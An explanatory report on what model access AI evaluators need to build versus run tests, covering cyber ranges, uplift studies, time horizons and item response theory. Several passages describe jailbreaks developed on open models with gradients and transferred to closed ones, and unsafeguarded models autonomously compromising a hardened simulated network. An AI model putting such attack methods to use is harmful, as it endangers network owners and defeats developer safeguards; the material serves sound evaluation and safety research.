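# Model access for building an AI evaluation and for running it

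## What are the stages of an evaluation, and what does each kind of model access allow?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, made up of a set of tasks, the instructions and tools the model gets for them, and a rule for scoring what it does. AI companies evaluate their own models, and government bodies, nonprofit groups and academics evaluate them too. Many evaluations test frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, for abilities that someone could misuse, such as helping to make a weapon or break into a computer network. Most frontier models are closed, which means that outsiders can send text in and read text out, but the model's files stay on the developer's servers. An outside tester therefore depends on the developer for any access before release, and for anything beyond what a paying customer gets.

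Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy memo from Oxford, that the access required to develop an evaluation is "not necessarily the same" as the access required to conduct it. The target model is the one that evaluators finally test and report a score for. Developers can make some evaluations "model neutral", without access to the target model, but they need that access to develop others. A proxy model is a different model, often older or openly released, on which developers try things out while building the evaluation. To be model-neutral in the full sense, an evaluation must also give comparable results on different models, which is harder to achieve.

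The memo establishes by argument that a gap can exist. It does not compare versions of the same evaluation built with and without access, so it does not show how often a gap occurs.

### Five stages

There is no agreed list of the stages of an evaluation, though published guidance tends to treat building and running one as separate work. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, sets out a four-stage method for developing an assessment and gives separate advice on conducting it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, covers how to run existing evaluations but not how to build new ones. When considering model access, it helps to divide the work into five stages: deciding what to measure, writing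 the tasks and scoring rules, piloting, validating, and running.

In principle, deciding what to measure doesn't require a model. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences in which researchers turn a broad idea into an explicit definition before designing instruments to measure it. In their main example, text that demeans social groups, someone has to choose the groups, define "demeaning", and list the patterns of language that count, such as comparing people to animals. This work is theoretical, and they want policymakers, users and members of the affected groups to take part in it. In practice, results from models also influence what gets measured. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) developed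 its question sets and its picture of the risks together, revising each in light of the other. Any reasonably capable model could supply results for that purpose.

Subject experts do most of the work of writing the tasks and scoring rules. For open-ended questions, they also write guidance on what makes an answer correct, partly correct or wrong. If the evaluation tests an agent, a model that uses tools and carries out many steps by itself, the builders also write a scaffold. This is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. They can write the scaffold without access to the target model, but they will want some model to test it on.

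In piloting, people or models attempt the draft tasks so that the builders can find faults. The UK institute typically runs two or three rounds, with humans, AI systems or both answering, before it finalises a question set. If the answers are hard to grade, that suggests the guidance needs rewriting. A proxy model is sufficient for piloting.

Validating means checking that the test measures what its builders intended. They may have human experts take the test so that they can compare scores. When a second AI model does the grading, they check its marks against those of human graders. This check depends on the target model, because a grader that marks one model's answers accurately can make mistakes on another's. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that when the institute tests a system from an unfamiliar family, or one much more capable than its predecessors, experts typically grade 50 of the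 new system's answers for each question set, and the institute compares those grades with the automated ones. The general reason, according to Wallach and colleagues, is that evidence of an instrument's validity in one context does not automatically carry over to the next. Even a simple test therefore can't be fully validated until the target model is available.

In the running stage, evaluators give the target model the finished tasks and record its scores. They usually begin with elicitation, which means bringing out what the model can do by adjusting prompts, tools or the amount of computing it may use for an answer. The International Network also advises small trial runs on part of the data to catch bugs before spending the full budget.

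The UK AI Security Institute's process gives a fair idea of when an evaluation needs the target model. According to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its staff document, review and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model. They also write down their approach to elicitation in advance, but they can't finalise the prompts and settings until they have access.

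Thurnherr and colleagues warn that the stages of an evaluation can overlap. When evaluators find a model's best performance by hand, trying a prompt, reading the output and trying again, they develop the method on that particular model, and developing it can require about as much access as conducting the evaluation. Interpretation also overlaps with building, because readers may need to know how the evaluation was built, including what access the builders had, to understand what a score means.

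### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for depth of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the definitions that later work on AI evaluation builds on. They describe how far an evaluator can see into the model, a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training.

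With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs. Some developers also show the model's written reasoning. Black-box access is enough to ask a model a set of questions and mark the answers.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C. To estimate how often the model picks C, a black-box evaluator has to ask the question many times and count, whereas an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read off the figure from a single query.

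White-box access is full access to a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the weights or the input would change the result. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of white-box access with political flattery, a model's habit of adjusting its answers to suit the user's views. Sample conversations can reveal the habit but can hardly rule it out. An evaluator with access to the activations could train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from them whether the user had mentioned being conservative or liberal. If no probe could do this, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

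The borders between these categories vary between papers. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also sorts access into three levels, but it counts fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box and only more customised training as white-box. The newer usage suits services that let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. However, two evaluation reports can both use "grey-box" for different kinds of access, so a list of what the evaluators could do is more useful than the label.

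An older scheme, from Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), lists five kinds of access without using colour labels: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting the internals, modifying the internals, and a "meta" category for training data, related models and background information. Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers, and concluded that basic sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time but might not be for later models. Only 15 of those papers were about evaluation, and the models were those of early 2023, so the finding is best read as a description of that period.

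None of these schemes specifies whether the builder or the runner has the access, and building an attack can require more access than running it. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of 2023, were developed on openly released models. Researchers used white-box methods, which required gradients, to find inputs that broke an open model's safeguards. They then sent the same inputs to the closed model, which required only the ability to send a message.

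### Version, information and time

Depth is only one part of what an evaluator gets. Charnock and colleagues treat the information that comes with a model and the length of the testing period as separate matters. They list the version of the model under depth, but it should be treated separately too. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) adds the question of which group receives the access, which matters in practice when one organisation builds the evaluation and another runs it.

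The version of the model matters because developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters. Two evaluators with black-box access can get quite different answers to the same question about explosives if one is using the public model and the other a copy without those safeguards. The AI Security Institute asks for both versions. Testing the version that the public will use shows how well the safeguards hold, and testing the other shows what the model can do without them.

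Information about a model includes the topics in its training data, the results of the company's own tests, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any user's message. An evaluator who sees a model fail a question can use the system prompt to work out whether the model lacked the knowledge or was following an instruction to hold back. Casper and colleagues call access to this information "outside-the-box" access. It helps people who build evaluations as much as those who run them, because they can use it to decide what to test.

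The length of access most directly affects the split between building an evaluation and running it. Charnock and colleagues observe that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or write a scaffold suited to the model. With a short access period, however deep the access, evaluators therefore have to build the evaluation on proxy models before they receive the target model.

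### A chemistry test from start to finish

The example here is an imaginary written test of 200 open-ended questions on practical chemistry, kept small so that it is easier to follow. Real tests of this kind can be much bigger. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* introduced ChemBench, a collection of more than 2,700 question–answer pairs, and used it to compare open and closed models with human chemists.

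| Stage | Work on the test | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to measure | Chemists and risk specialists settle on one skill, say, working out why a reaction failed | No model |
| Writing tasks and scoring | Chemists write 200 questions and a marking guide for each | No model |
| Piloting | Students and an open model answer the drafts; the chemists repair unclear questions | Black-box access to a proxy, or none if only people answer |
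| Validating | Chemists sit the test for comparison; experts check the automated grader | Black-box access to a proxy, then to the target for 50 sample answers |
| Running | Evaluators settle the prompts, put the questions to the target and record its scores | Black-box access to the target |

Building this evaluation requires no more than black-box access, and the target model isn't used until late in validation. A university chemistry department with no link to any AI company could do the work.

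Tuning prompts uses up test questions. If evaluators adjust their prompts on the same questions they later use for the reported score, that score comes out too high, so the International Network recommends splitting the test into separate sets. As a rule of thumb, it suggests two to five questions for free exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. On a 200-question test, that might mean 4, 146 and 50. If a model gets 60 percent right on 50 questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way at the 95 percent level; with all 200 questions, it would be about 7. Builders who expect evaluators to tune the prompts afresh for every model should probably write a longer test, and they have to decide that long before they know which models will be tested.

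Refusals also complicate the evaluation. Some practical chemistry is closely related to making poisons or explosives, and a public model may decline to answer questions about it. Its score then reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend reporting correct answers both as a share of all questions and as a share of those the model attempted, which at least makes the refusals visible. To find out what the model would have answered, evaluators need a version without safeguards, though their access to it can still be black-box.

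A chemistry quiz is close to the easiest case for builders. Thurnherr and colleagues name three factors that can make building a test harder. First, a model-neutral test is harder to build when elicitation relies on techniques specific to one model, or on repeated adjustment to one model and one task. Second, if the developer is going to release the model openly, people who build misuse tests need to be able to fine-tune it, because anyone bent on misuse will be able to. Third, when testing happens before release, companies have more commercial secrets to guard, so access is harder to obtain even if builders need no more of it.

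## Can a test be built without access to the model it will be used on?

Many tests can be built without access to the model they will be used on. Builders usually need little or no access to it, while the people who run the test need more than an ordinary customer gets. This holds for expert-written question sets, simulated environments for agents, and studies of how much a model helps people without expert training, though the difference in access between building and running is much larger for some of these than for others.

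### Question sets written by experts

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's method: drafting the questions, writing the grading guidance, eliciting the model's best performance, setting up an automated grader, and collecting human scores for comparison. Elicitation is the only step that cannot begin until the target model is available.

Each draft question should relate to a specific route to harm and read like something the person in that scenario would ask. Drafts are often "exam-like" instead, and fixing them takes knowledge of the likely users more than knowledge of the model. Builders also try to avoid questions whose answers a model could have memorised. This is harder for outsiders, who can search the web for an answer but can't search a company's training data.

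Credit for partly correct answers lets scores rise gradually as models improve. The grading guidance also has to match the question. If full credit under the guidance depends on giving two items from a list of five, the question must specify two. Trial answers from any competent model will expose mistakes like that.

The automated grader is a second model, and builders adjust its instructions until its marks agree with those of experts, who typically have PhDs in the subject. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The institute's finished sets typically reach 0.75 to 0.90. Builders can do this work on answers from proxy models, except for the recheck on 50 answers when the target model is unfamiliar.

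Human scores can be collected without a model, but they are easy to get wrong. The institute found that when people earned a base rate per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard. Before large studies, staff now ask colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme.

Running the finished set takes little work. The institute typically collects five answers to each question and averages the grades, because a model's answers vary. A 200-question test therefore requires 1,000 answers of perhaps 100 to 400 words each, which an ordinary paid account could probably handle. Running the set becomes difficult when the questions touch on a dangerous subject.

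### How refusals distort a score

Suppose a model could answer 70 of 100 questions correctly but refuses a random 40 of the 100. On average, it could have answered 28 of those correctly, so it scores 42, which is 70 percent of the 60 questions it attempts.

Dividing the number of correct answers by the 60 attempted questions gives the true figure of 70 percent, but only because the refusals in this example are random. Real models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and they may know those better or worse than the rest. In the table, the model always knows the answers to 70 questions, and only the choice of which 40 it refuses changes.

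| Questions the model refuses | Correct answers | Share of all 100 | Share of the 60 attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 40 | 42 | 42% | 70% |
| 40 that it could have answered | 30 | 30% | 50% |
| The 30 that it could not answer and 10 that it could | 60 | 60% | 100% |

Changing the denominator doesn't fix this, because the evaluators don't know what the refused answers would have been. Refusals can also make the published score fall while ability rises from one model to the next. If the model's successor could correctly answer 90 of 100 questions but refuses 60 at random, it scores about 36.

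OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests using hostile prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates wouldn't carry over to plain questions, but it seems clear that the newer model refuses more often.

The remedy is the version without safeguards that the AI Security Institute asks for, which means a "Helpful Only" model and the ability to switch off any other safeguards around it. If the model is closed, only its developer can provide this access, but the chemists can write the questions without it.

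### Simulated environments for agents

To test an agent, builders make an environment for it to act in. UK AISI's early cyber tests were mostly "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on from adapting public puzzles because they were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely represented the monitoring that real defenders do. It replaced them with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines that an attacker has to work through.

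Building a range takes security engineers and servers, and its scoring rule can work for any model, such as whether the agent obtained a particular password. There is already a market for ranges. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, from the US security company SpecterOps, offers dozens of ready-made scenarios for testing AI, which would be difficult if each one depended on a particular model. The institute has also used its ranges on different companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete one called The Last Ones, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

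The clearest recent example is Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The agent started on a machine with hacking tools but no login details for the company's systems, and had to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department.

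| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

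Several conditions made the range easier than a real network of the same design. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result doesn't describe what a member of the public could do with the released model. No security staff watched for intruders. The institute had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is good evidence that these models can take over a well-defended network once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

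The institute started building Zero Energy before OpenAI released any of the three models. The work took five months. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, dates the GPT-6.2 Astra test to 10 to 13 November, so the work must have begun by about mid-June. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and both Astra models later. It may already have been training the Astra models while the institute was building, since it ran preliminary cyber evaluations on Astra while still calling it an upcoming model. Either way, the institute built the test without using the models. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they "blew through" the new tests "the first time we tested".

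Running the range took far more than building it did, at least in access to the model:

- **A version without safeguards.** A refusal at any step can end an attack that depends on dozens of them, so refusals do more damage here than in a question set.
- **High usage limits.** GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Twelve runs of that size come to nearly 900 million tokens and about 185 hours. The four-day testing period had only 96 hours, so the institute must have run several copies at once. The bill would have been only about $2,000.
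- **A record of what the model wrote and did.** The institute reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it could not have learned from a success rate. Visible reasoning also helps evaluators to tell a lack of skill from a broken tool or a quiet refusal.
- **A contained environment.** Evaluators are asking a model with its safeguards off to attack computers, so they have to make sure it can reach only the simulated ones. The institute kept internet access off throughout.

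### Studies of how much a model helps people

A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the model or only existing tools, such as internet search, and compare the results. In studies of misuse risks, the participants are often novices, because a model might let them do what previously took an expert.

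Building a test requires a task, participants and a way to mark their work, but not the target model. The task is the hard part, because it must be harmless and yet show whether the model would help with something harmful. The same task can be used as the models change. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with this design by METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its participants were doing research work, so it is not evidence about novices. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

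A proxy model helps the builder decide how many people to recruit. Suppose 20 percent of novices succeed with internet search alone. By the standard calculation, a study needs about 80 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 40 percent with a model's help. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent, it needs about 290. Without some idea of how much current models help, a builder has to guess whether to pay for the smaller study or the much more expensive one.

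The runner needs access for everyone in the AI group to a version of the model that doesn't change during the study. The AI Security Institute puts uplift studies in its most intensive tier of testing, which can take several weeks. If the public model refuses to discuss the task, the runner also has to give novices a version without safeguards, which a company has good reason to worry about. A well-chosen harmless task may avoid this problem.

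### Finding broken tasks and setting difficulty

Builders who don't need the model they will test still want some capable model to help check the tasks. A task that nobody has solved may be very hard, or it may have a missing file or a wrong answer key. If a model solves a task suspiciously fast, there may be a shortcut the builders overlooked. Human testers can find many of these faults, but a model can attempt every task many times for a few dollars. The model must be capable enough to reach the fault. For example, a model that can't get past the outer machines of a network won't reveal an overly permissive router setting deeper in.

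Difficulty is a bigger problem, because a test can't rank models if they all pass or all fail. METR measures a task's difficulty by recording how long it takes skilled people who have the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. This lets a builder label the task's difficulty before the target model exists. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human time, that it would complete about half the time.

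The method has needed ever longer tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the best models could solve almost everything in even its expanded set, which made its estimates imprecise. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR published results on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).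 On METR's original plot, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months.

At that rate, the best models' horizon grows about 2.4 times in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. Cyber skills may not grow at the same pace as software skills, but the comparison suggests why the institute expected the range to last much longer than it did. Builders who base a test's difficulty on the models they have will tend to make it too easy for the models they end up testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the same problem with an outside evaluator's challenges. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent in two categories where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94 and 85, so those categories can no longer show improvement.

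The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold, and a test builder with only human completion times couldn't have seen this.

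The human times are unreliable for the longest tasks. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that some come from expert estimates or quality checks because reliable measurements are lacking. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Human times are therefore better for tracking a trend than for determining precisely how hard one new test is.

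Some builders instead set a test's difficulty by running it on a model. The US Department of Energy describes a tool called Stormbreaker that makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. This approach avoids guessing the difficulty and needs only black-box access, but builders have to create the test while running it, and the resulting difficulty is specific to that model.

Models can't yet replace the people who build evaluations. Newsroom America reports that in a November study, METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

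### The memo's three cases

Thurnherr and colleagues, whose policy memo drew the distinction between access for building and access for running, apply it to three cases.

| Case | Needed for building, according to the memo | Suggested builder |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, tested with near-white-box attacks and elicitation | Extensive model access, rare skills and classified information | Government institutes |
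| Help with bioweapons from unclassified information, tested with uplift studies | Subject expertise but no model access | Funded outside groups, possibly also AI companies under a mandate |
| Cyber misuse, tested with black-box attacks | Subject expertise but no model access | Funded outside groups, possibly also AI companies under a mandate |

The case for building a test without access to the model is strongest for uplift studies. The METR pilot shows that researchers can keep the task fixed and change the model. Thurnherr and colleagues make an exception for models that a developer will release openly. The only other qualification is that a proxy model helps with planning.

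In the bioweapons-instructions case, government biologists can write the questions and the marking guide without any model. Attacking the model does need extensive access, but the attacks are partly meant to get past refusals, and a developer can remove much of that need by supplying a version without safeguards. The argument for keeping this work inside government therefore depends more on the classified information than on model access.

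The cyber case is the doubtful one, partly because the memo is inconsistent about it. Its text says that developing black-box adversarial tests doesn't require "extensive" model access, but its summary table omits "extensive". Which claim is right depends on what the test contains. If the test is a target for the model to attack, such as a cyber range, Zero Energy supports even the table's stronger claim. If it is a set of prompts that try to talk the model out of refusing, the stronger claim looks wrong, because people usually write such prompts by trying one, reading the refusal and trying again. Thurnherr and colleagues themselves list this kind of repeated adjustment to one system and one task as an obstacle to model-neutral tests.

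A builder could reuse attacks that worked on older models. OpenAI does this with GPT-6 Astra, rerunning jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods, but it also has people inside and outside the company look for new ones. Old attacks tend to work less well on newer models. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41 percent of requests, compared with 8.5 percent for Astra. A low figure on an old set shows that the developer has dealt with known attacks, but it is little help in predicting what a patient attacker would find next. As part of its standard testing, the AI Security Institute develops new attack strategies once it has access to a model.

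The memo can still be read as correct, because it is mainly concerned with access beyond what the public has, and anyone with an account can refine attacks on a model once it is on sale. That option doesn't exist before release. Even afterwards, an ordinary account may not be enough, because OpenAI makes its models more cautious for accounts that it assesses as higher risk, and an account that sends attack prompts all day could easily be assessed that way. A government that funds outside groups to write cyber attack tests should probably also arrange live access for them, since they need black-box access, but no more than that, while they build the tests.

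## What makes an evaluation model-neutral, and how can that be checked?

Evaluators use "model-neutral" for two properties, and an evaluation can have one without the other. The first is that evaluators can run it on any model without rewriting it, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls "modularity". The second is that a given score means the same thing for every model. A multiple-choice quiz in English is modular because almost any language model can take it. But if its builders kept only the questions that one company's model got wrong, a score of 40 percent is a much better result for that model than for a rival.

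Full model-neutrality also requires the second property, so that equally able models have equal expected scores. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes it as a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. That paper is about people and language models, which may fill in the same personality questionnaire for different reasons, but the condition also applies to comparisons between two models.

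Bias can enter an evaluation through the tasks, the way a model produces its answers, or the scoring, and one of these can be neutral while another is biased. Suppose a mathematics test has fair questions and a correct answer key, but the scoring program reads only answers that the model puts in a box. A model that often omits the box will score badly for a reason unrelated to mathematics.

Wording can have a similar effect. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) reports tests of seven open models on eight benchmark tasks, with 20 rewordings of each question. The original wording overstated some models' ability and understated others', and the direction of the error varied by task. On one task, smaller Qwen and Gemma models scored higher than larger ones from the same family with the original wording, but lower when scores were averaged over the rewordings. The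 rewordings didn't change the questions' content, so a builder who checked only content would have missed the problem. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and frontier models may be less sensitive to wording.

### A statistical definition of a neutral question

Item response theory comes from psychometrics, the science of designing tests for people. It separates the properties of a question, or item, from the ability of whoever answers it. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that model i solves item j is

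σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the item's difficulty, and a_j is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability.

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving the item. If the model's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent when a_j is 1 and 88 percent when a_j is 2. When a_j is close to zero, the curve is nearly flat, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that even some strong models then fail the item.

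The ability estimate can differ from the raw score. With this formula, it depends on the sum of a_j over the items the model solved, so correct answers to more discriminating items count for more. In an example from *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), two models both answer 83.3 percent of questions correctly but have estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder and more discriminating items.

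An item is neutral if its discrimination a_j and difficulty b_j don't depend on which model is answering. If an item with a_j = 1 has difficulty 0 for one company's models and 1 for another's, two models of ability 1 have a 73 percent and a 50 percent chance of solving it. If discrimination differs instead, which company's models have the advantage can depend on their ability. For example, an item might have difficulty 0 for every model, but an a_j of 2 for company X's models and 0.5 for company Y's. At ability 1, X's models succeed 88 percent of the time and Y's 62 percent. At ability −1, X's succeed 12 percent of the time and Y's 38 percent. Averaged over the two ability levels, both companies' models succeed 50 percent of the time, so the item looks fair.

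Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, or DIF. To test for it, they estimate each test-taker's ability, sort test-takers into bands of similar ability, and compare the groups' success on one item within each band. There is DIF only if company X's models do better on the item than company Y's models of the same ability, so a general advantage in ability doesn't count as DIF.

DIF analysis finds items that are out of line with the rest of the test, but it can't find a fault that the whole test shares, because it estimates ability from the same questions. If every question is harder for Y's models by the same amount, perhaps because all of them use a format that Y's models handle badly, the statistics will show Y's models as less able. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) runs into this problem with translated benchmarks. A model's overall performance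 depends on the language, so there is no clear way to match a group tested in one language with a group tested in another. To find a shared fault, evaluators have to change something, such as the format or the wording, and see whether the models' ranking changes.

### DIF in tests of language models

In May 2025, the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* described the use of item response theory to find differential item functioning (DIF) across model families as "still nascent". Researchers have since tried it on several well-known benchmarks.

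In the largest of these studies, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used published results for thousands of open models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks. For each question, they estimated how much a family's success differed from what its models' abilities would predict. They then kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again. To avoid circular reasoning, they chose the questions using models from one set of owners and ranked models from another.

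The overall rankings hardly changed. Only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of all pairs of models from different families swapped places. The picture was different for pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other:

| Benchmark | Close pairs that swapped on the low-DIF half | Close pairs that swapped on a random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
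| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random halves matter because any shorter test will reorder some close pairs. On four of the five benchmarks, removing the family-dependent questions reordered far more close pairs than expected by chance. Some of that excess appeared between models of the same family, so family differences explain only part of it. The size of the excess also depends on how ability is estimated. A different method reduced it from 16.9–28.6 percentage points to 7.5–23.1.

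No family gained on every benchmark, so evaluators can't correct for the bias with a fixed score adjustment. Zheng and Yang also had two AI models label the content of the most family-dependent questions, and found no type of content that explained the pattern. A builder therefore probably can't spot such questions by reading them. For most safety tests the harm is small, since a test of a few hundred questions can't reliably separate models one point apart anyway. The bias matters more when someone uses a one-point lead on a leaderboard to claim that one company's model is better.

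Safety tests can also combine several abilities, which makes DIF harder to interpret. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HarmBench, a set of prompts that test whether models refuse harmful requests. The researchers used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted at Stanford, and compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had a similar overall tendency to refuse. Of 398 prompts, 13 showed DIF between the two companies' models, or 17 by a second method. When the researchers matched models separately within each of three types of prompt (direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text), the number fell to 1, or 2 by the second method.

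To see how that can happen, suppose half the prompts ask for copyrighted text and half ask for help with a crime. X's models refuse 90 percent of the copyright prompts and 50 percent of the crime prompts, and Y's models do the reverse. Both refuse 70 percent overall, so an analyst who matches them on the total will find that every prompt favours one company. This happens because the total combines two behaviours that the companies' models have to different degrees, even though no individual prompt is faulty. In HarmBench itself, modelling a single ability predicted held-out results clearly less well than modelling separate abilities for the three types. Reporting a score for each type is a better remedy than deleting the flagged prompts.

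Stewart and colleagues do not claim that the remaining differences between the companies are unreal, because matching on a narrower score can also absorb a real difference. They also found no DIF between closed and open models, although the average scores were far apart, at 0.776 and 0.507. Two groups can therefore score very differently on items that behave the same way for both.

Test builders don't need privileged access for any of this, but they do need results from many models. Zheng and Yang used a table of right and wrong answers that other researchers had released, and didn't have to query a model for their main result. The table covered between 1,823 and 5,000 models per benchmark, whereas a team building a new test of dangerous abilities may have results from only ten. With so few, the estimates of difficulty and discrimination are unreliable. Builders also can't include a target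 model that they don't have yet. They can show that the items behave alike across existing models, but they have to assume that the same will be true of the next one. Once that model is available, evaluators can compare its success on each item with the success that the item's difficulty predicts, and read the answers where the two differ most.

### Filtering questions against a model

Builders often introduce bias by using a model to decide which questions to keep. They discard the questions a strong model answers correctly because they want the test to stay hard as models improve.

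Suppose two equally able models, A and B, each solve 500 of 1,000 draft questions, and B solves 150 of the 500 that A fails. Then both models solve 350 questions, each solves 150 that the other fails, and both fail the remaining 350. Their scores on the finished evaluation depend on which of these questions the builders keep.

| Questions kept | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
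| Those that A fails | 500 | 0% | 30% |
| Those that B fails | 500 | 30% | 0% |
| Those that both fail | 350 | 0% | 0% |
| Those that at least one fails | 650 | 23% | 23% |

Keeping only the drafts that A fails makes B look far better than A. Keeping only the drafts that both fail restores the tie between them but biases comparisons with other models. A third model, C, which also solves half of all the drafts, including 70 of the 350 that both A and B fail, would score 20 percent while A and B score zero. In practice, A would score slightly above zero on the drafts it failed, because it will sometimes solve on a second try what it missed on the first.

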